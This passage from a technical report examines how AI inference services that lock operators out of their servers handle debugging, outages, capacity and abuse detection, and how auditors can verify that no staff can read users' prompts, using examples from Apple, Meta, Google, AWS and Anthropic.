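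Such an error is also awkward to test on protected hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that NVIDIA's profiler stops tracing GPU code in confidential mode and that GPU timers can return negative durations. Both restrictions are deliberate, since detailed timings could leak data. To use those tools, an engineer needs a debug mode or an unprotected machine, where the error may not occur.

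A memory leak does less damage. Suppose a program on each node fails to release 100 megabytes an hour and the node has 50 gigabytes to spare. The node will run out of memory after about three weeks, but a weekly release restarts the program well before then. Engineers who copied Meta's metrics would see memory use rising for the whole machine but not which program was responsible. They can tolerate that for a while, because leaks made up only about 1% of the inference-engine failures that Ranganathan and colleagues counted.

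Fernhill faces the worst choice when an intruder gets into a node. Rebooting the node removes the intruder's program but also destroys the evidence. In the attack on Apple's virtual research node, for example, the file that Sentry's founder planted was on a disk that becomes unreadable after a full restart. Leaving the node running would preserve the evidence, but Fernhill has no way to log in and collect it.

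Fernhill should drain the node first, so that no more questions arrive, and save any records kept outside it. Meta monitors its host machines for new processes, kernel modules, hardware changes, network connections and SSH logins, and an intruder inside the virtual machine can't edit the resulting records. These may show where data went, but probably not which questions it contained. So if the node restarts daily and answers 2,000 questions a day, Fernhill would have to warn the firms behind up to 2,000 questions.

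### Three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic has publicly described a case in which privacy limits slowed a diagnosis. In August and early September 2025, three bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse. The first appeared on 5 August, when a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer prompts. snowan's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* reports that it affected 0.8% of requests at the start.

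On 29 August a routine change in load balancing made the error far more common. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reported that it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, and some users had repeated problems while others noticed none.

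Two more bugs appeared with deployments on 25 and 26 August. One made Claude occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other affected how the model narrows its choice of next token to the most probable candidates. Anthropic used a fast approximate method for this, and a compiler bug sometimes made it return the wrong ones.

Anthropic deployed the routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared. *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public incident record, reported on 12 September that staff had found the root causes and deployed mitigations. Anthropic closed the incident on 17 September.

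Privacy rules contributed to the delay. Anthropic wrote in its postmortem, quoted by Willison in *Anthropic*, that its controls limited how and when engineers could see conversations, particularly those that users hadn't reported as feedback. This "prevents engineers from examining the problematic interactions needed to identify or reproduce bugs".

These limits were access controls on a service that stored conversations, and engineers could still examine some of those conversations. With a sealed node that discards each prompt, engineers would have had only what users chose to send them, so diagnosis might have taken longer.

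Anthropic gave other reasons as well. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Each bug also produced different symptoms on different platforms. *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that the company had no clear way to connect complaints with recent infrastructure changes, even when complaints jumped on 29 August. Anthropic didn't say how many days each problem added, so the case supports the claim that privacy limits slow diagnosis but doesn't show by how much.

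Full access might not have helped much with the compiler bug, whose behaviour depended on which operations ran around it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic fixed the problems with rollbacks, corrected routing and an exact method for choosing tokens, all of which Fernhill could do without shell access.

In a later case that had little to do with privacy, InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic had traced about six weeks of complaints about Claude Code, its programming tool, to three overlapping changes, which it resolved in April 2026. One was a limit on how much the model wrote. Neither automated tests nor employees' own use had caught the problems, which InfoQ attributed to staff and customers not using the same thing. Fernhill's synthetic requests would have the same weakness if they reached the model with different settings from a lawyer's requests.

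### What Meta has reported

Meta has run locked nodes for a very large service, so its engineers should know more than most about repairing them. Hui, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a 25-minute talk about Private Processing at the Confidential Computing Summit on 24 June 2026, which included "Debugging CVMs in production" (CVMs are confidential virtual machines). The published abstract describes the talk as covering operational lessons from deploying these machines at WhatsApp's scale, but it only lists topics, without findings, repair times or examples of outages.

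According to Meta's white paper, operating-system logs never leave the virtual machine, so engineers get that information through the remote diagnostic service, which can also provide more detailed system figures at a limited rate.

Meta also has an option that Fernhill lacks. The company says that if a serious flaw weakens its privacy guarantees and no fix is available soon, it will consider switching off Private Processing and the features that depend on it. WhatsApp users would lose their message summaries but could still send messages, whereas a similar shutdown at Fernhill would cut customers off from the whole product.

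### How much downtime Fernhill can afford

Fernhill promises the law firms that its service will work 99.9% of the time each month. The remaining 0.1% is its error budget. In a 30-day month, that comes to:

30 × 24 × 60 × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes

A 10-minute rollback fits within the downtime allowance, but a three-hour build and review would use more than four months' worth. This calculation assumes that every outage is total. If Fernhill instead weights each minute by the share of requests that fail, small faults use very little of the allowance. The repair times below are invented.

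| Outage | Share of requests failing | Time to repair | Budget used |
|---|---|---|---|
| One broken node out of 200 | 0.5% | 10 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Bad release on 10 trial nodes | 5% | 20 minutes | 1 minute |
| Bad release on every node | 100% | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Fault in every release, affecting some prompts | 2% | 255 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| Fault in every release, affecting all prompts | 100% | 255 minutes | 255 minutes |

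The 20-minute repairs allow five minutes to notice the fault, five to decide and 10 to roll back. The 255-minute repairs allow five minutes to notice, an hour to diagnose, three hours to build and review a new release, and 10 minutes to install it.

Trying each release on 10 nodes first saves 19 minutes of budget in this example, so it is Fernhill's least burdensome precaution. The trial catches a fault only if it runs long enough for the fault to appear, so it would probably miss a bug that affects one request in a million.

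One of Fernhill's own security rules could spoil the rollback. To stop a thief from steering traffic, Fernhill caps the number of nodes anyone can take out of service at once. If the cap is 20, a full rollback needs 10 rounds of 10 minutes. The share of failing requests drops by a tenth after each round, so the rollback alone uses 55 minutes of the budget:

10 × (1.0 + 0.9 + 0.8 + … + 0.1) = 55

Fernhill could lift the cap for rolling back to the previous release if two people approve it. An attacker with one stolen login still couldn't drain the fleet.

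The outage in the last row of the table is the main problem. An expired certificate built into every release could cause one, because rolling back to an older version wouldn't help. An engineer with shell access might replace the certificate on all the nodes within half an hour and stay within the budget, but without that access Fernhill would use up nearly six months' budget in an afternoon.

### The case for keeping an emergency shell

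Someone could cite that afternoon as a reason to keep break-glass access. An outage definitely harms lawyers with a hearing the next morning, while a supervised login only might cause harm. Long repairs are also common. Of the incidents Ranganathan and colleagues studied, 28% needed a hotfix, an urgent change to code or configuration, which was the slowest kind of repair. The slowest quarter of incidents took at least 32 hours to bring under control in April 2025 and at least 49 hours in May.

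Locking the nodes also shifts the pressure to act quickly onto the release process. At two in the morning, a tired reviewer may approve an emergency release that sends too much text to the logs, and that release will run on all 200 nodes. A recorded shell session on one node would expose far fewer people. Google's argument for keeping remote logins also still applies, because nobody can design a fixed command for a disaster they haven't foreseen.

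This is a serious argument, and the point about rushed releases is the hardest to answer. But an emergency shell is there even when there is no emergency, so a thief can look for a way to open it at any time, and a court can order the company to use it. An insider who wants to read prompts can also cause an outage and then volunteer to fix it. The law firms can confirm that a node contains a shell but not that nobody has misused it, whereas a bad release at least leaves an entry in a public log.

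The Microsoft figures also support keeping shell access less than they first seem to. Ranganathan and colleagues describe engineers who had runtime logs and dashboards, and nothing in their account suggests that the nodes were sealed against logins, yet repairs still took days. The study doesn't show how many of those incidents were shorter because someone logged in.

Fernhill can prevent some of the worst outages. A test node with its clock set 30 days ahead would have revealed the certificate's expiry a month early. Removing the shell is the better choice for a service that handles clients' secrets and can tolerate occasional outages of a few hours. A service that helps dispatch ambulances might reasonably keep it and tell its users so.

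### Compromises between a shell and nothing

Fernhill could require several parties to approve each login, as in the scheme for locked crash dumps. But all of them would have to answer the phone at night, and if that took 40 minutes, it would use up almost all of the month's downtime budget. Fernhill could also promise the lawyers only that any access would be approved.

A node could also erase user data before letting anyone in. It would stop accepting requests, destroy the key for users' connections, wipe prompts and weights from memory, and only then open a shell. It could return to service only after a full restart. It would be hard to prove that the wipe is complete, since a prompt can exist in several forms in several places. A reboot would erase memory more reliably, but it would also erase the faulty state the operator needed to examine.

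The production image would also have to contain the shell, and a bug in the erasing code would turn the shell into a back door. Apple's rule against widening access while a node is running would forbid this design.

Fernhill's debug build has a shell, but the lawyers' software rejects it. The best compromise is to start this build on the suspect server. This lets engineers test the same machine that failed, which matters if one of its GPUs makes arithmetic mistakes.

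They still can't see the memory from the moment of the failure, and they have to guess which prompts to try. Fernhill also has to decide whether the key service will give the debug build the real weights. Random weights are enough for most hardware tests, but a numerical error may appear only with the real weights, and anyone who debugs with those could copy the model.

### Spare machines and slower ones

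A locked service needs more hardware, partly because protection slows it down. Published measurements from 2026 differ on how much. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) compared protected and unprotected servers on Google Cloud for Anonym, a company owned by Mozilla. The unprotected server produced 17.7% more tokens per second with a small model and 21.1% more with a larger one. Users of the protected server waited 21.8% and 27.8% longer, respectively, for the first token.

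The protected server also reached its limit sooner. When it was handling 32 requests for the larger model at once, users typically waited 20.8 seconds for the first token, compared with 2.9 seconds without protection. Wang and colleagues advise reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity as a starting point.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports a performance loss of 1% to 3% on newer hardware with well-configured software, and 30% to 40% with standard settings. Most of the difference comes from how often the processor sends instructions to the GPU. Each instruction travels over an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer than usual. vLLM sent about 185 instructions for every step of text generation, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5. Recording the sequence once and replaying it with a single instruction removes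 nearly all of this delay.

*EnclaveX* (2026) found that the loss on NVIDIA's H200 shrank as servers handled more requests together and longer inputs, which would suit Fernhill's lawyers. The software that checks and encrypts requests adds a little to the loss. In *OpenPcc*, it took time equal to a single-digit percentage of the time the GPU spent on the model's own calculations.

Suppose Fernhill would need 160 ordinary nodes in its busiest hour. With a 3% loss it would need 165 protected nodes, and with the larger gap that Wang and colleagues measured it would need 194. Fernhill also wants to be able to take 20 nodes out of service for updates and repairs, which brings the total to 185 or 214. Its fleet of 200 is therefore either large enough with room to spare or too small, depending on how well its engineers tune the software.

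Test machines add to the cost because they have to match production, including the processors, GPUs and confidential mode. Ten of them would cut the search for a one-in-a-million crash from three and a half days on one machine to a little over eight hours, but they equal 5% of the production fleet and generate no revenue.

Staff time is harder to estimate. Somebody has to review every log field, but the published lengths of the two outside audits of Meta's service don't include routine work by Meta's own staff.

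As of early December 2026, Apple, Meta, Google and AWS do not appear to have published repair times, outage counts or staffing costs for their locked services, so outsiders cannot tell whether these services break down more often or take longer to repair than ordinary ones.

### Abuse that nobody can look into

Locking out engineers also locks out the staff who investigate misuse. Some abuse is visible only across many conversations. *Clio* (2024) describes a system in which AI models analyse millions of conversations with Claude and report overall patterns, so that people don't have to read them individually. According to ZenML, Anthropic used it in late September 2024 to find a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. The accounts' prompts had a similar structure, which an investigator looking at one conversation would probably have missed.

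A node that deletes each prompt after answering it can't make that comparison. Fernhill could run a classifier on the node that refuses obviously harmful requests and counts the refusals. The count might show that refusals had tripled overnight, but investigators couldn't read the requests to find out whether an attacker or a faulty classifier was responsible.

Fernhill could store conversations inside a protected machine, run a system like Clio there, and release only broad patterns. It would then have to give up its promise to discard the lawyers' questions, and protect weeks of stored text from the same operators. Anthropic accepted that tradeoff for its most capable models when it adopted its 30-day retention rule. Fernhill knows which law firms use its service and can close a firm's account, so it needs the stored text less than a service open to anyone does.

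## Checking that operators are really locked out

Fernhill has given up shell access, memory dumps and much of its ability to investigate abuse, but a law firm can't see this from outside, because a service that had kept these abilities would answer the lawyers' questions just as well. The firm can hire an auditor or read published audits. Either way, it needs to know what to check and how much each kind of evidence can prove.

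### Getting the exact claim in writing

An auditor should first ask for the promise as the company would word it in a contract, including everything it excludes, because publicity tends to be broader. In *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge*, published by Global Security Mag, AWS wrote that Nitro eliminates any mechanism for AWS staff to reach customer data. The claims that AWS gave NCC Group to review in 2023 were narrower. One covers a server's own storage and encrypted network disks, according to *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the German version of NCC Group's report. That claim doesn't cover unencrypted network disks, which customers can also choose.

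Fernhill might promise, "No employee or contractor of Fernhill or its cloud company can read a lawyer's questions, or the answers, on a production node, even during an outage." The exclusions would include the size and timing of requests, physical attacks on the processor, and anything a lawyer chooses to send to the support desk.

The auditor should also check whether the company itself could still obtain users' data. In its review for Google, NCC Group concluded that a rogue administrator should not be able to do so, but that Google as an organization still could. For example, Google could make Borg Prime, the internal system that certifies its servers, authorize a modified server that copies everything. Google wrote in its own brief that an external auditor had validated that the design "meets strict privacy and security guidelines", but that sentence doesn't mention this exception.

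### Matching the claim to the access paths

The auditor next compares the claim with the inventory of access paths. Fernhill's promise covers any way of reading a question, and therefore every path that exposes prompts, but its evidence may cover fewer paths. If Fernhill has a report on its logs and nothing on snapshots, the auditor has to test the snapshots herself or record that they are untested.

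Because Fernhill wrote the inventory, she should also draw up her own from a running node, listing its open ports, attached devices, accounts and outgoing connections. This can be a large job. When NCC Group reviewed the outgoing connections that Google permits, it had more than 370 service dependencies to consider and could give them only a light review. Some of the links to descriptions of those services returned nothing.

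### Inspecting the production image

The auditor needs the image that production nodes run. To confirm that she has it, she calculates its measurement herself and compares it with the transparency log and with an attestation report from a live node. She also needs every other image that the client would accept, because checking one image proves little if the log also lists one with a shell. Trail of Bits found, and Meta fixed, three flaws that would have prevented researchers from effectively listing all the images Meta used for user data.

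She then searches the image for shells, SSH, debuggers, profilers, interpreters and package managers. She can't rely on file names, because BusyBox, a program common on small Linux systems, can pack a shell and dozens of other commands into a single file, and anyone can rename that file. So she should also look for accounts that permit logins, list every program that starts automatically, and search the remaining code for places where it launches other programs. Finally, she starts the image on a test machine and tries to connect over the network, through the serial console and from the host.

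If Fernhill gives her the source code, she still has to check that the image was built from it. She can do this if the build is **reproducible**, meaning that the same source and tools always produce a bit-for-bit identical image. She can then build the image on her own computer and compare its fingerprint with the one in the log. Ordinary builds often fail this test for trivial reasons, such as a timestamp inside a file.

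Trail of Bits found that outsiders could not rebuild Meta's images from public sources, and rated this a high-severity problem. In April 2026, it wrote that Meta had made progress but full reproducibility remained challenging. Apple's builds aren't reproducible either, and Dittmar and colleagues found that its programs contain no symbols, the function names that a compiler can leave in a finished program. Researchers can still study these programs, but they must work out each function's purpose from its machine instructions.

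Reproducible builds also make later audits easier. When Fernhill changes one line of code, the auditor can rebuild both versions and see which files differ. Without reproducible builds, many files may differ for unimportant reasons, which makes a small malicious change easier to miss. But a rebuilt image contains any back door that was in the source, so somebody still has to read the source. The auditor also has to check settings separately. Bakos Lang and colleagues concluded that fully verifiable transparency at Meta would require all files and binaries to be open source and covered by attestation.

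### The signature check that Apple's service seems to skip

Published source code can also mislead an auditor if production doesn't run part of it. Dittmar and colleagues found an example in Private Cloud Compute. They reverse-engineered the software on a Mac and an iPhone and confirmed that it uses Apple's protocol. Then they tampered with the tokens a device sends as proof that it may use the service.

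Each device holds a long-lived token, which it uses to obtain batches of one-time tokens. Each request carries the long-lived token and a one-time token. The researchers overwrote parts of the long-lived token with zeros and sent requests with it. The node rejected tokens with a damaged challenge or key identifier but accepted those with a damaged signature. Apple's published source contains code to check that signature, but the researchers concluded that the check does not currently seem to be active.

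The researchers found other differences between Apple's documentation and the service. According to the documentation, the node checks that a one-time token came from the long-lived token sent with it, but the service accepted mismatched tokens from two Macs. It also accepted the same one-time token two to five times. The researchers reported their findings to Apple, which clarified its documentation but didn't change the protocol or the checks.

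None of this shows that an Apple employee can log in to a node or read a prompt. The tokens control who may send requests, and the sender still needed a valid one-time token. The study did not search the nodes for shells, test their logging or examine their crash handling. The lack of symbols and reproducible builds makes hidden access harder to rule out, but it isn't evidence that it exists.

A value stored with each one-time token can link it to the device's long-lived token, showing which requests came from the same device. Apple gives all the parts needed to make this link only to the node that processes the request, so its protection against linking depends partly on keeping people, including operators, out of that node.

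The study gives an auditor reason not to assume that production performs a check just because the published source contains it. Dittmar and colleagues don't establish why the signature check was inactive. If a setting controls it, the auditor should find out what else that setting, or others like it, can turn off. If the running program differs from the published source, she needs to examine the program itself. A log filter could also be in the source but inactive in production, which might leak a prompt.

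### Offering the client a debug build

Fernhill's debug build has a shell, and the lawyers' software is supposed to refuse it. The auditor can test this by setting up several nodes that each have one thing wrong:

- the debug build on genuine hardware;
- the production image with the processor's debug mode switched on;
- the production image with a GPU in its DevTools mode;
- a release that Fernhill has withdrawn;
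- the production image on outdated firmware;
- a server that presents an attestation report from an earlier connection.

The client should refuse all six and accept an unmodified node. Without the unmodified node, a client with a broken network connection would pass. The auditor controls the receiving nodes, so she can also check whether any part of a question arrived before the client raised an error. The client fails if any of the text left the lawyer's computer, even if an error message followed.

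A lesser finding in the Trail of Bits list was that a transparency check could fail silently. The auditor should therefore test the client without access to the log and again with incomplete proofs, and confirm that it stops in both cases.

She should repeat the tests against the key service, which should withhold the weights from each faulty node. She also needs to record the fingerprint of the client software she tested and compare it with that of the program on the lawyers' computers.

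### Planting a secret and looking for it outside

An image without a shell can still leak text through its ordinary outputs. To test for leaks, Fernhill sets aside one production node, and the auditor sends it prompts containing an invented phrase, such as `heron-quartz-7719-violet`, that should appear nowhere else. She captures everything that leaves the node, including its logs, metrics, crash reports, network traffic and anything written to the host's disk.

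Most of her prompts should cause errors, because the error messages might include the prompt text. She can send a prompt that is too long, a damaged file, a number where the software expects a word, or Arabic text mixed with emoji. Some requests should time out, and others lose their connection halfway through. She then searches the captured data for the phrase, fragments of it, and encoded forms such as its token numbers.

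She also has to show that her search works by running it on a test node with unrestricted logging, where it should find the phrase. If it doesn't, finding nothing in production isn't evidence that the phrase is absent there.

A clean result has a statistical limit. If a fraction *p* of requests leak, the chance of seeing no leak in *n* independent requests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives approximately:

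*n* = 3 ÷ *p*

If an auditor sends 3,000 requests and none leak, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 requests leak. Ruling out a leak rate of one in a million would take about three million requests. Either result applies only to the kinds of request the auditor sent.

Searching for a phrase doesn't work on metrics, which contain only numbers. Instead, the auditor can have a colleague toss a coin to decide whether to send a short or a long prompt, and then she can try to tell from the exported metrics which one was sent. If she is right at least 15 times in 20 rounds, the metrics probably reveal the length of prompts, because someone who was only guessing would have about a 2% chance of doing that well. She should run the test both when the node is quiet and when it is busy.

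Fernhill has to provide a reliable way to trigger a crash, since nobody can attach a debugger to the node. A prompt that crashes the current release is ideal. Otherwise Fernhill can build a test release with one extra command that stops the inference program, and the auditor can compare the two images to make sure nothing else changed. The auditor should capture the data herself instead of relying on the company's tools, as NCC Group had to in Google's crash demonstration.

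She also needs the list of approved log fields, because a field may carry text only in circumstances she didn't test. When Apple announced its service in 2024, Trail of Bits wrote that a complete analysis of the service's logging would depend on whether Apple released that list.

Apple lets outsiders do some of this work in its Virtual Research Environment, where they can send requests to demonstration models and modify or debug the software. NCC Group found in 2025 that auditors of Google's service needed access to internal systems, so in effect only Google and the auditors it admitted could verify whether someone had compromised a component.

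### Tracing who can approve changes

The checks so far cover the node only as it is on the day of the test. To find out who could change it, the auditor follows one recent release, one settings change and one firmware update from the first request to the running machine. She records each person and automation account that took part, and each one that could have made the change alone.

The most useful figure is the smallest number of people who could restore shell access. If one engineer can sign a release, add it to the log and start the rollout, the number is one, even if company policy requires a review. If the client also requires an outside auditor's signature, the number is at least two. The count includes anyone who can edit an automation account's instructions.

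The auditor should review the repair rules separately. Google showed NCC Group one set of administrative permissions for a server under installation or repair and a stricter set for a running server. According to Google, the looser permissions require a fresh installation and can't expose data while the service is loaded. NCC Group judged the rules appropriate but didn't analyse how Google enforces them. It also warned that some settings packages might contain security-relevant values without appearing in Google's transparency log.

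With Fernhill's permission, the auditor can then use one employee's account to try to approve her own release, supply a forbidden setting and install old firmware. The systems should refuse each attempt, and somebody should notice it. Redford and Kuan reported that AWS regularly tests its monitoring and its staff's response, including by having internal teams play the attacker. AWS's design also uses short-lived credentials and quotas to limit how many machines someone can affect by misusing authorized access.

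### What published audits can prove

A customer who can't commission these tests has to rely on other people's reports, which differ greatly in what they examined.

| Review | Method | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Redford and Kuan on AWS Nitro, 2023 | Interviews, design documents and screen shares | Practical testing, the hypervisor, Nitro cards, firmware, physical security |
| Trail of Bits on Meta, 2025 | Documents, source code and tests of deployed machines | The log filter, physical attacks, AMD and NVIDIA firmware, outside companies' services |
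| Bakos Lang and colleagues on Meta, 2025 | Mainly source code, with some tests in development environments | Outside companies' services and software dependencies |
| NCC Group for Google, 2025 | Documents, source code and configuration | The AMD-based confidential computing platform and the phone apps |

In NCC Group's Nitro report, Redford and Kuan reviewed the system's design against seven AWS claims about operator access and found that it fully supported all seven. They interviewed senior engineers, including the lead developer, and read internal documents. A claim would have failed only if the design could not meet it, and NCC Group doesn't guarantee that AWS built the system as described. Liguori wrote that the report validates AWS's statements, which is true only of the design. The report is good evidence that AWS intended to leave no login, but it can't rule out one left in by mistake.

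AWS has since worked further on part of what the review excluded. In 2026, it described the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small part of the hypervisor that all access to customer data must pass through. The company formally verifies this engine, proving mathematically that a model of the software has certain properties in every possible state. For those properties, a proof is stronger evidence than any number of tests. The proof doesn't cover the people who approve releases, and its value depends on how closely the model matches the running code.

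The Trail of Bits review examined a working system in much more depth. Six consultants worked from 3 to 28 February 2025 for a total of 12 engineer-weeks, with two spent on the design, six on infrastructure and four on code. Trail of Bits assumed that the attackers included Meta insiders with physical access. Its staff ran modified hypervisors against the protected machines and sent large amounts of automatically generated input to the interfaces between host and machine.

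Trail of Bits found 28 issues, of which eight were high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational. After two rounds of checks on the fixes, it recorded six of the high-severity issues and all the medium ones as resolved, and the other two high-severity issues as partly resolved. It also found no indication that Meta could see user data during processing or that the service kept that data afterwards.

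The AWS report has no findings and the Meta report has 28, but these counts don't justify ranking AWS above Meta, because Trail of Bits tested deployed machines for the Meta report and the Nitro reviewers did no practical testing. A second team also tends to find different problems. The titles of Trail of Bits' findings don't mention the virtual network card that Bakos Lang and colleagues counted among their most notable discoveries. For operator access, the two Meta reviews are more useful together, because NCC Group examined the log filter that Trail of Bits left out.

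Apple's SOC 3 report is a different kind of evidence, an accountant's opinion on whether a company followed its own controls. Ernst & Young concluded that Apple's controls over node provisioning were effective. Before Apple issues a node's certificate, a toolkit runs five validation checks. The process, which requires several people, compares the node's software with the transparency log and looks for signs that the hardware changed after it left the factory.

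The SOC 3 report covers a full year of operation, unlike a short security review, so it is useful evidence that Apple kept unapproved machines out of the service, though not that the approved software never leaks a prompt. EY did not assess physical security at Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, which house some of the equipment, but Apple reviews those companies' audit reports every year. The report is meant for Apple's management, its enterprise customers and members of one of its research programmes. Others may read it on certain conditions, but EY says they may not rely on it.

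Bug bounties give outsiders a reason to keep looking for flaws after an audit ends. Apple pays for reports of accidental disclosure and offers up to $100,000 for running unattested code from a privileged network position. Its payment for the telemetry flaw shows that bounties can work. But a year without reports is weak evidence that operators are locked out, because nobody knows how many researchers looked or how hard they tried.

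### Checking again after changes

An audit covers only the versions the auditors saw. Both teams examined Meta's service in the first half of 2025, and Meta has revised its white paper twice since then. Apple's move to Google Cloud was a larger change, because evidence about nodes with Apple's chips can't be used to judge how well the new nodes work.

Fernhill can't pay for a full audit of every software release, but much of the work can run automatically. The auditor's tools can compare each new image with the last one, offer the client the six faulty nodes and repeat the planted-secret tests. She then reads only the files that changed. A person needs to review any new log field or setting and any change to the firmware or the host.

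Fernhill should trace approvals again when people change jobs or when it reorganizes its automation, and otherwise perhaps twice a year. It should repeat the whole procedure when it moves to a new cloud provider or a new kind of processor. If a security fix has to stay secret for a while, Fernhill can follow Trail of Bits' advice to Meta and hire an independent reviewer to examine the change and publish the result.

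### A verdict on a service with no shell

Suppose a company called Brindle runs a chatbot for accountants on 100 nodes and advertises that "nobody at Brindle can read your conversations". An accounting firm hires an auditor, who reports the following.

| Check | What the auditor found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | Covers all staff and all conversations, with no exclusions | Clear, but very broad |
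| Access paths | Brindle's inventory omits settings and crash dumps | Failed |
| Production image | No shell, SSH, debugger or package manager | Passed |
| Debug builds | The client refused all six faulty nodes | Passed |
| Planted secret | Absent from normal logs and metrics, but present in a crash dump | Failed |
| Approvals | Two people approve releases; one can change settings | Failed |
| Later changes | Brindle checks each new image but not new settings | Failed |

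Brindle has done the most visible part of locking out operators well. Nobody can log in to a production node, and Brindle can't add a shell without publishing a new measurement. An ordinary security questionnaire might not cover anything beyond this.

The crash dumps make the advertised claim false. When the inference program crashes, the node saves its full memory and uploads it to a store that 12 engineers can open. Each node crashes about once every 25 days, so the fleet produces four dumps a day. If each contains 20 conversations and Brindle keeps it for 90 days, the store holds:

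4 × 20 × 90 = 7,200 conversations

No attacker is necessary. An engineer who opens a dump to investigate a crash can read the conversations in the course of normal work.

A worse problem is that one person can change what the nodes log. Each node reads its log level and log destination from a file on its host after the hardware has taken the measurement. When the auditor set the log level to `debug` and sent the planted phrase again, the phrase reached the log server. The node's measurement stayed the same, and the client gave no warning. One deployment engineer, or a thief with that engineer's login, could do this on all 100 nodes.

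The auditor therefore grades Brindle's service as recorded access, although its login controls alone would qualify as attested removal. Brindle qualifies for even the lower grade only if it logs who opens each dump and who edits each setting. Until it fixes both problems, Brindle can truthfully advertise only that its staff can't log in to production nodes. The accounting firm should not send client records based on that claim.

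Brindle should turn off the dumps first, because they expose conversations every day, and then move the log settings into the measured image. The auditor would then have to inspect the new image, repeat the crash and settings tests, and confirm that one person can no longer change what the nodes record. Clients must also reject the old release. Brindle must also delete the 7,200 conversations already in its store and any copies in backups or on engineers' own computers.
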